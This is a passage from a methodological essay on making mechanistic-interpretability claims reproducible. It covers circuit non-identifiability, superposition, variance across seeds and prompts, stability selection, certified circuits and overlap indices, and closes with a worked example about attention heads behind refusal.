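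In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks small enough to check every circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit on its own and found 85 that made no errors. They then found an average of 536 consistent ways to explain each of these circuits as a combination of logic gates. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so more examples could hardly have narrowed these down.

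Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in harmless extra connections, but choosing the simplest explanation didn't leave a single one in these experiments. The median number of explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. It fell when the researchers trained a network to compute several functions at once, though only up to four functions. A language model has far more neurons but also far more tasks, so these results can't predict how many explanations it would allow.

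Chen, Jin and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit that could identify indirect objects with every other edge set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and both answered every prompt correctly, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.04.

Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of GPT-2's 32,491 edges, so the circuits shared about twice as many as expected despite the penalty, although the paper describes this overlap as close to chance. Twenty searches without the penalty, which differed only in their random starting values, also selected some edges more often than chance predicts. The resulting circuits had 987 edges on average, and only 20 edges appeared in all of them. Together they used 6,560 different edges, whereas 20 random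 sets would have used about 15,000, so many different circuits work but they come from a limited part of the network.

Circuits like these can exist because the contributions of many edges add up. If 20 edges each add 1 to the logit difference, and the model answers correctly whenever the total is at least 10, then any ten of them are enough. That gives 184,756 possible circuits of ten edges, and each shares no edges with the circuit made of the other ten. Chen, Jin and colleagues prove more generally that if contributions add up approximately linearly and the correct answer wins by a clear margin, a large enough network contains several circuits with little overlap that give the same answers. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that some heads consistently lower performance. A circuit that leaves these out can match the full model with only some of the helpful heads, which allows even more combinations.

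Fewer circuits can meet a stricter criterion. In another experiment with GPT-2, Chen, Jin and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find circuits and varied what the circuits had to reproduce. When a circuit only had to choose the right name, the two least similar circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06. When it had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, the lowest index was 0.34. The average circuit also grew from 320 to 499 edges, so some of the additional edges probably had little to do with the task.

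To separate non-identifiability from sampling noise, researchers can hold the prompts fixed and change only the search's random starting values, so that any remaining variation can't come from the choice of prompts. They can also repeat the search with more and more prompts. The Jaccard index between the circuits found should approach 1 if sampling noise is the only problem, but it will level off below 1 if the criteria allow several circuits. A more direct test is to search for a second solution by penalising overlap with the first.

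Finding a second circuit doesn't show that the model has a backup. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed the first circuit's edges from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. The second circuit worked on its own but failed alongside the rest of the network. This failure is partly a result of the search method, which also favours circuits whose removal makes the remaining network fail. They conclude that both circuits are active during normal operation, but running each one in isolation can't establish that.

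### A feature spread over many neurons

A list of neurons can also change because neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction (superposition). Each neuron then contributes to several features, and each feature depends on many neurons. Refusal depends on how far the neurons' combined contributions move the residual stream in a particular direction.

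Suppose four neurons contribute 1.5, 1.3, 0.6 and 0.6 to this movement after one fine-tuning run, and 0.6, 0.6, 1.3 and 1.5 after another. The total is 4.0 both times, so later layers receive the same signal, but the top two neurons in the first run are the bottom two in the second.

Even a small error in estimating a direction can considerably change which neurons have the highest weights. For example, a direction might assign a weight to each of 10,000 neurons. If the weights are roughly normally distributed and two estimates of the direction have a cosine similarity of 0.95, their lists of the 100 highest-weighted neurons will share only about 67 neurons, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.50.

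This suggests a test for fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model. For each run, take the set $D$ of neurons that are on its list but not on the other run's list, and add up what safety training changed in their output:

$$u = \sum_{k \in D} \overline{\Delta a}_k\, v_k,$$

where $\overline{\Delta a}_k$ is the average change in neuron $k$'s activation and $v_k$ is the vector it writes to the residual stream. If the neurons differ but the two vectors $u$ point the same way, the runs have found different contributors to the same direction. If the vectors are unrelated, a shared direction can't explain why the behaviour is the same.

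There is some evidence that directions are stable in this situation. Chang and colleagues found that refusal directions from different rounds of safety training on one pretrained model were nearly the same. But they didn't compare neurons, so it is unclear whether a list of neurons would have varied more.

Researchers may also use a subspace spanned by several directions, but a large enough subspace always looks stable. The average squared cosine between two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space is $k/d$. In the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama-2-7b, that is 0.2% for ten dimensions but 50% for 2,048. To support a claim of stability, the overlap between subspaces therefore needs to exceed this chance level, just as an overlap between lists does.

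Makou and colleagues tested the coarsest unit, the whole residual stream. They copied its value at the final token from a prompt with tokens of one frequency to a prompt with tokens of another. In the four larger Pythia models, the output switched to the source prompt's answer in at least 94% of cases. The success rate for copying between frequency bands was within 0.4 percentage points of the rate for copying within a band.

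This experiment shows that the models represent the answer in the same form for rare and common tokens, but it is weaker evidence that they compute it in the same way. The result comes from the layer where copying worked best, which was the last layer in two of these models and in the last fifth or so of the network in the other two. By then the stream may already contain the answer, and two different mechanisms could both have written it there. Copying in the first three layers never changed the output to the source prompt's answer.

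### Two readings of instability

When the list of components changes across repeats, the mechanism may be real but described in too much detail. "These 20,000 neurons" may be too specific, while "this direction" or "heads that copy earlier tokens" would stay the same. Alternatively, the mechanism may be partly a product of the method, because an arbitrary choice in the search determined what it found.

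Several findings by Makou and colleagues favour the first reading. The edges common to all five conditions often involved heads with a recognisable role in copying. In the largest model, this common core included all 25 heads that attended from the final position to the token to be copied. Heads that mainly attended to the start of the text, and so contributed nothing to copying, were rarer in the core than elsewhere. If the search had picked edges arbitrarily, the core would not have corresponded so closely to a mechanism that other researchers had already described.

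Testing whether components work under other conditions is also more informative than measuring their overlap. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for different frequency bands had a Jaccard index of 0.37, but the edges outside the common core helped on other bands 97% as much as on their own. In the small models that had learned two separate routes to an answer, the circuits for the two routes had a similarly low index of 0.21, but edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other. Both Jaccard values would have suggested separate mechanisms, but the transfer test showed that only the small models had them.

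The second reading is better supported when the list of components depends on something that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which ACDC tests the heads. Chen, Jin and colleagues also changed only the names in their indirect-object prompts and found that a gradient-based search selected different edges, and that larger circuits agreed less. Some of this may be sampling noise, but a general claim about how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects shouldn't depend on which names the prompts use.

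A circuit that works only under the intervention used to find it is another warning sign. Makou and colleagues found their circuits by giving all edges outside them activations from a corrupted prompt. When they set those edges to zero instead, accuracy in the larger models fell to near chance. The circuits are therefore sufficient only in combination with the background activity from the corrupted prompt. This doesn't prove that they are artefacts, because setting so many edges to zero can disrupt any network.

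The choice of method can also determine whether a circuit works. For Pythia-160m, EAP-IG and ACDC circuits of the same size had a Jaccard index of 0.42, but the EAP-IG circuits had an accuracy of only 15%, compared with 92% for the ACDC circuits.

A model may compute refusal along a stable direction while the particular neurons a study lists depend on its cut-off, search order and choice of prompts. Whether this is a problem depends on how people use the list. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if its purpose is to predict or control behaviour. For example, a monitor can use any set of neurons that predicts harmful answers well. But a developer who protects one list of neurons from tampering needs to know that an attacker can't disable refusal through others, and a successful patching experiment on that list can't show this.

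## How can a claim about components be made reproducible?

Researchers can make a claim about components more reproducible by repeating the part of the experiment that adds the most uncertainty, keeping only components that recur, and testing the components found in one training run in the others. Existing methods for finding recurring components mainly address changes in prompts, so a separate test is needed to check whether the components recur after retraining.

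### More prompts or more seeds?

In the earlier example, harm scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 between seeds, 6 between prompts and 3 for the interaction between seeds and prompts. The table applies the same variance formula to larger designs. The last column is for a comparison of two safety-training methods that have separate runs but use the same prompts.

| Design (seeds per method) | Standard error of one average | Standard error of the difference |
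|---|---|---|
| 5 seeds, 200 prompts | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 5 seeds, 400 prompts | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 10 seeds, 200 prompts | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Doubling the prompts improves the estimate of a single average far more than doubling the seeds, but doubling the seeds helps more with the difference between the two methods, because the prompts' shared difficulty cancels. The remaining variance is $2(a^2/S + c^2/(SP))$, most of which comes from the seeds. The cancellation is complete only if no prompts suit one method especially well. A patching effect is also a difference, but effects can vary a lot between prompts, so researchers should estimate the three standard deviations from the effects themselves.

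Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives a formula for the number of paired seeds needed to detect a true difference $\delta$ in 80% of studies at the 0.05 level:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the difference for one pair of runs. Here $V$ is $2(0.16 + 9/200) = 0.41$, so a difference of one point needs 4 pairs and half a point needs 13. Doubling the prompts would reduce 13 to 12. The formula uses the normal distribution, so it is too optimistic when the answer is only a few pairs.

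Reveron-Fonseca studied agents trained to fetch a ball in a small grid world, with 30 seeds for each of two designs. About ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point difference in success rate. Using a yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent had learned the task would have required about a hundred, because 76% of the variation in the verdicts came from randomness in the evaluation. A list of components also gives a yes-or-no verdict on each one, which is a good reason to publish their scores too.

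Training with a new seed usually takes much more compute than scoring a new prompt. If one training run takes as much compute as scoring $k$ prompts, the most efficient number of prompts per run for the paired comparison is $(c/a)\sqrt{k} = 7.5\sqrt{k}$. For $k = 1{,}000$ that is about 240 prompts, and the rest of the compute budget should go to more seeds.

Sampling several answers per prompt can also help more in a paired comparison than in an unpaired one. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, after pairing, randomness in the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On a coding benchmark with 164 problems, pairing and averaging reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to 2–4. But rerunning a model on the same questions measures only the randomness in its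 answers, and Wang criticises studies that report this as the only source of noise.

Researchers rarely know the standard deviations in advance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses existing data to estimate how much variance each source contributes, then projects the standard error of possible designs. A small pilot estimates the variation between prompts well but the variation between seeds poorly. With three seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between seeds runs from about half to six times the estimate. With ten seeds, it runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

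*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends varying as many sources of randomness as possible, after finding that random starting weights mattered much less than the split between training and test data. Varying every source at once gives a realistic estimate of the total variation, but it can't show which source made a list of components change. A stability study therefore also needs some repeats that vary only one source.

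### Keeping the components that recur

Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, developed for problems such as finding relevant genes, turns repeated searches into a single list:

1. Draw a random half of the data without replacement.
2. Run the search on that half and record what it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep everything selected in at least a share $\pi$ of the searches. Values of $\pi$ between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give similar results.

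If each search selects $q$ of $p$ components on average, the expected number of irrelevant components on the final list is at most

$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}.$$

The bound follows from splitting the data into two halves that share no prompts. If an irrelevant component is selected in one half with probability $q/p$, it is selected in both with probability $(q/p)^2$. A component selected in a share $\pi$ of all halves must be selected in both halves in at least a share $2\pi-1$ of such splits. An irrelevant component meets that condition with probability at most $(q/p)^2/(2\pi-1)$, and summing over at most $p$ irrelevant components gives the bound.

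For a search that selects 20 of 1,024 attention heads, the bound is 0.5 heads at $\pi = 0.9$ and 2.0 at $\pi = 0.6$. For one that selects 20,000 of Llama-2-7b's 352,256 neurons, the bound is about 1,400 neurons even at $\pi = 0.9$. Lowering it to one irrelevant neuron at the same $\pi$ would limit each search to about 530 neurons.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, so those genes could have no real relationship with the outcome. A standard method, tuned in the usual way, selected 14 shuffled genes. The first four genes that stability selection chose were all unshuffled. When they also added randomness to the search itself, it chose all six unshuffled genes before any shuffled one.

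The bound assumes that all irrelevant components are equally likely to be selected, and that the search does no worse than guessing. The first assumption is doubtful for neurons, because a ranking by activation change can favour neurons that are always very active. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, prove a bound that needs neither assumption, but it limits the number of kept components that a single search would rarely select, whether or not they are relevant. If a search picks the same irrelevant neuron every time, stability selection will keep it.

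Redundancy causes the opposite error. If a model needs either head A or head B and each search finds one of them at random, each head appears in about half the searches and a cut-off of 0.9 removes both. Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that one can also count how often a search selects at least one member of a group. Here, that would be 100% of searches. For near-ties, researchers would want the strict cut-off because it drops the interchangeable components and keeps the fixed core.

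Researchers can apply the same idea to training runs, for example by keeping only neurons that appear on the lists from at least four of five runs. If each run selected 20,000 neurons independently at random, only about 17 would pass. Runs that share a pretrained model aren't independent, so the number of irrelevant neurons that pass could be much higher.

### Guarantees against changes to the data

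Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to guarantee that small changes to the data won't change a circuit. Their method deletes each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs the circuit search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. If a component appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the searches, by a margin that chance can't explain, the method certifies it as part of the circuit. It certifies components that are absent equally often as outside the circuit, and leaves the rest undecided.

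The guarantee covers any dataset that differs from the original by at most $r$ added, removed or replaced examples. A changed example can affect a search only if it survives the deletion. All $r$ changed examples disappear with probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, so they can alter a component's selection rate by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. A rate above $\tau$ therefore stays above one half as long as $\tau - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^r) \ge 0.5$, which gives

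$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the settings for images, $r$ is 1.

Anani and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that the certified circuit stays the same, but their proof covers only the majority decision. Suppose a component appears in 95.1% of searches. Replacing one image could lower that to 55.1%, which is still a majority but below the 95% needed for a new certificate. A researcher who repeated the whole procedure could then get a circuit without that component.

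The paper tests the method on image classifiers and on GPT-2 small. On three language tasks unrelated to safety, the certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer edges than those from EAP-IG and were as accurate on prompts like those used in the search. For two of these tasks, $r$ was 42 and 50 on datasets of 100 prompts. These high values come from deleting 99% of the prompts, which leaves one prompt on average and none in 37% of the draws. With so many empty draws, a component can reach the thresholds of 85% and 90% only if the search also selects it from an empty dataset, or if the software discards empty draws. If the software discards them, the formula for $r$ no longer applies exactly.

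Anani and colleagues also repeated the certification with 40 seeds for each of 100 ImageNet classes, and found an average Jaccard index of 0.973. The seeds changed only which images were deleted. With 1,000 draws, a selection rate near 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so only components very close to the threshold could be selected under one seed and not another. The result shows that 1,000 draws are enough for a stable selection, but it is not evidence that the same components would appear in a retrained model, because every repeat used the same model.

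Repeated draws add little computation if the search scores each example separately. Anani and colleagues stored the scores for each image and reused them in every draw, so 1,000 draws took 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search. A method such as ACDC, which tests edges one after another, would need a new search for each draw.

### Is a Jaccard index of 0.8 a good standard?

Méloux and colleagues recommend that every circuit study repeat its search on bootstrap samples and report the average Jaccard index and how much the circuit's error rate varies. They also ask researchers to test other search settings and intervention strengths, and to disclose when a mechanism appears under only one of them. They tentatively suggest that a stable circuit should have an average Jaccard index of at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

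Only one of their own bootstrap results in the earlier table would pass, the one for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, whose circuit usually had a single edge. Requiring an index of at least 0.8 is very strict for small circuits. Two lists of $k$ components that share all but $d$ have an index of $(k-d)/(k+d)$, which reaches 0.8 only if $d$ is at most $k/9$. Two circuits of eight edges must therefore match exactly, while two lists of 20,000 neurons can differ in up to 2,222 neurons.

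For long lists the standard can be too lenient, because it ignores chance. The consistency index corrects for this. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) used it alongside the Jaccard index to check which medical variables a model selected. If two lists of $k$ out of $d$ components share $r$ of them, the consistency index is

$$\frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)} = \frac{o-f}{1-f},$$

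where $o = r/k$ is the overlap and $f = k/d$ is the share of components selected. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 on average for random ones. The table shows its value for lists that just reach a Jaccard index of 0.8.

| Share of components selected | Jaccard index expected by chance | Consistency index at a Jaccard index of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (20,000 safety neurons) | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.86 |
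| 50% | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 89% | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The lower rows are plausible, since the most accurate uncertified circuits that Anani and colleagues found for ImageNet contained 70% of the available components. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared several stability measures on all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features, and the only one not corrected for chance gave very different results from the others.

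When lists differ in size, researchers can use a measure by Nogueira and colleagues, which *A novel evaluation methodology for supervised Feature Ranking algorithms* (2022) describes:

$$1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i s_i^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)}.$$

Here $s_i^2$ is the variance across runs of whether component $i$ is selected (1 or 0), and $\bar k$ is the average list size. When all lists are the same size, the stability measure equals the average consistency index over all pairs of lists. It also has confidence intervals and a test for comparing two methods.

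An average can also hide two different results. If half of 100 resamples return one circuit and half return another, and the two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.65, the average pairwise index is 0.82, which passes even though there are two circuits. Méloux and colleagues found several peaks in the distribution of the index for GPT-2 small, so researchers should plot the pairwise values.

A threshold of 0.8 is a reasonable trigger for closer inspection, but it shouldn't decide whether a finding counts as stable. The consistency index, the list size and the distribution over pairs are more informative, though none of them shows whether the components that differ between lists matter for behaviour.

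### Using one run's list in another run

Patching can show directly whether differences between runs' component lists matter. Researchers can repeat safety training on the same pretrained model and find a list of components in each run. They then patch the components on run A's list in run B, using activations from run B, and compare the effect with that of patching run B's own list. If the two effects are about equal, the differences between the lists hardly matter for the behaviour being studied. If run A's list has a much weaker effect, it is specific to run A, even if the two lists overlap heavily.

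If the lists from runs A and B overlap a lot, run A's list will transfer fairly well to run B whatever its other components do. A useful control keeps the components that both lists share and replaces the rest of run A's list with random ones from the same layers. Any effect of run A's full list beyond that of the control must come from components that the search did not select in run B.

The test works for neurons and heads only if the runs share a pretrained model. Chang and colleagues found that even refusal directions transferred across pretraining runs only after a rotation.

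### A worked report

Suppose a team claims that 20 of a model's 1,024 attention heads produce most of its refusals. The team repeats safety training on one pretrained model with six seeds, with all weights trainable. In each run, it uses 400 harmful prompts from 40 templates to search for the 20 most important heads. It then tests those heads on 300 new prompts from 60 other templates, replacing each head's output with its average over harmless requests. The numbers in this example are invented.

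| What the team reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Changed between runs | Fine-tuning seed |
| Kept the same | Pretrained model, training data, search method, prompts |
| Fall in refusal rate after patching | 45 percentage points (95% interval 37 to 53) |
| 99 random sets of 20 heads per run, matched by layer | Average fall 2 points, largest 9 |
| Heads that recur in at least 90 of 100 half-samples of prompts | 17 of 20 in a typical run |
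| Average overlap between runs | 14 of 20 heads, or 70% (2% by chance) |
| Average consistency index between runs | 0.69 |
| Fall in refusal rate with another run's heads | 42 points |
| Fall with the shared heads plus random ones | 38 points |

The refusal rate fell by 41, 46, 38, 52, 44 and 49 points in the six runs. The standard deviation is 5.1, so the standard error over runs is 2.1. With the $t$ value for six runs, 2.571, this gives an interval from 40 to 50 for new training runs tested on the same prompts. Clustering by template gives a standard error of 3.5 over prompts. Combining the two standard errors gives $\sqrt{2.1^2+3.5^2} = 4.1$ and the wider interval in the table, which also covers new prompts of the same kind. That interval is slightly too wide because both standard errors include the interaction between runs and prompts.

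In every run, the selected heads had a larger effect than any of the 99 random sets, so the rank test gives p = 0.01 each time. This comparison takes 178,200 answers. It would take 34,200 with 19 random sets per run, the fewest that can give p = 0.05.

The Jaccard index for 14 shared heads is 14/26, or 0.54, so the lists would fail the 0.8 standard if the team applied it to training runs. But they overlap far more than chance would predict. Random lists would overlap by only 8%, even if all the heads came from the same eight layers. Another run's heads have 93% of the effect of a run's own. Replacing a run's six unshared heads with random ones reduces the effect by 7 points, while replacing them with the other run's choices reduces it by only 3. Some heads that the search missed in one run therefore still contribute to refusal there.

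Twelve heads appear on at least five of the six lists and could be called the core. Testing them in the same six runs used to choose them would favour them, so the team picks the heads that appear on at least four of five lists, tests them in the sixth run, and repeats this with each run left out. The refusal rate falls by 35 points on average.

The team could then write: "In this pretrained model, patching 20 heads selected after safety training lowers refusal of plainly harmful prompts by 45 points. About 14 of the 20 recur when we repeat the training with a new seed, and lists from different runs are nearly interchangeable." The team would need new pretraining runs to make a claim about other pretrained models.
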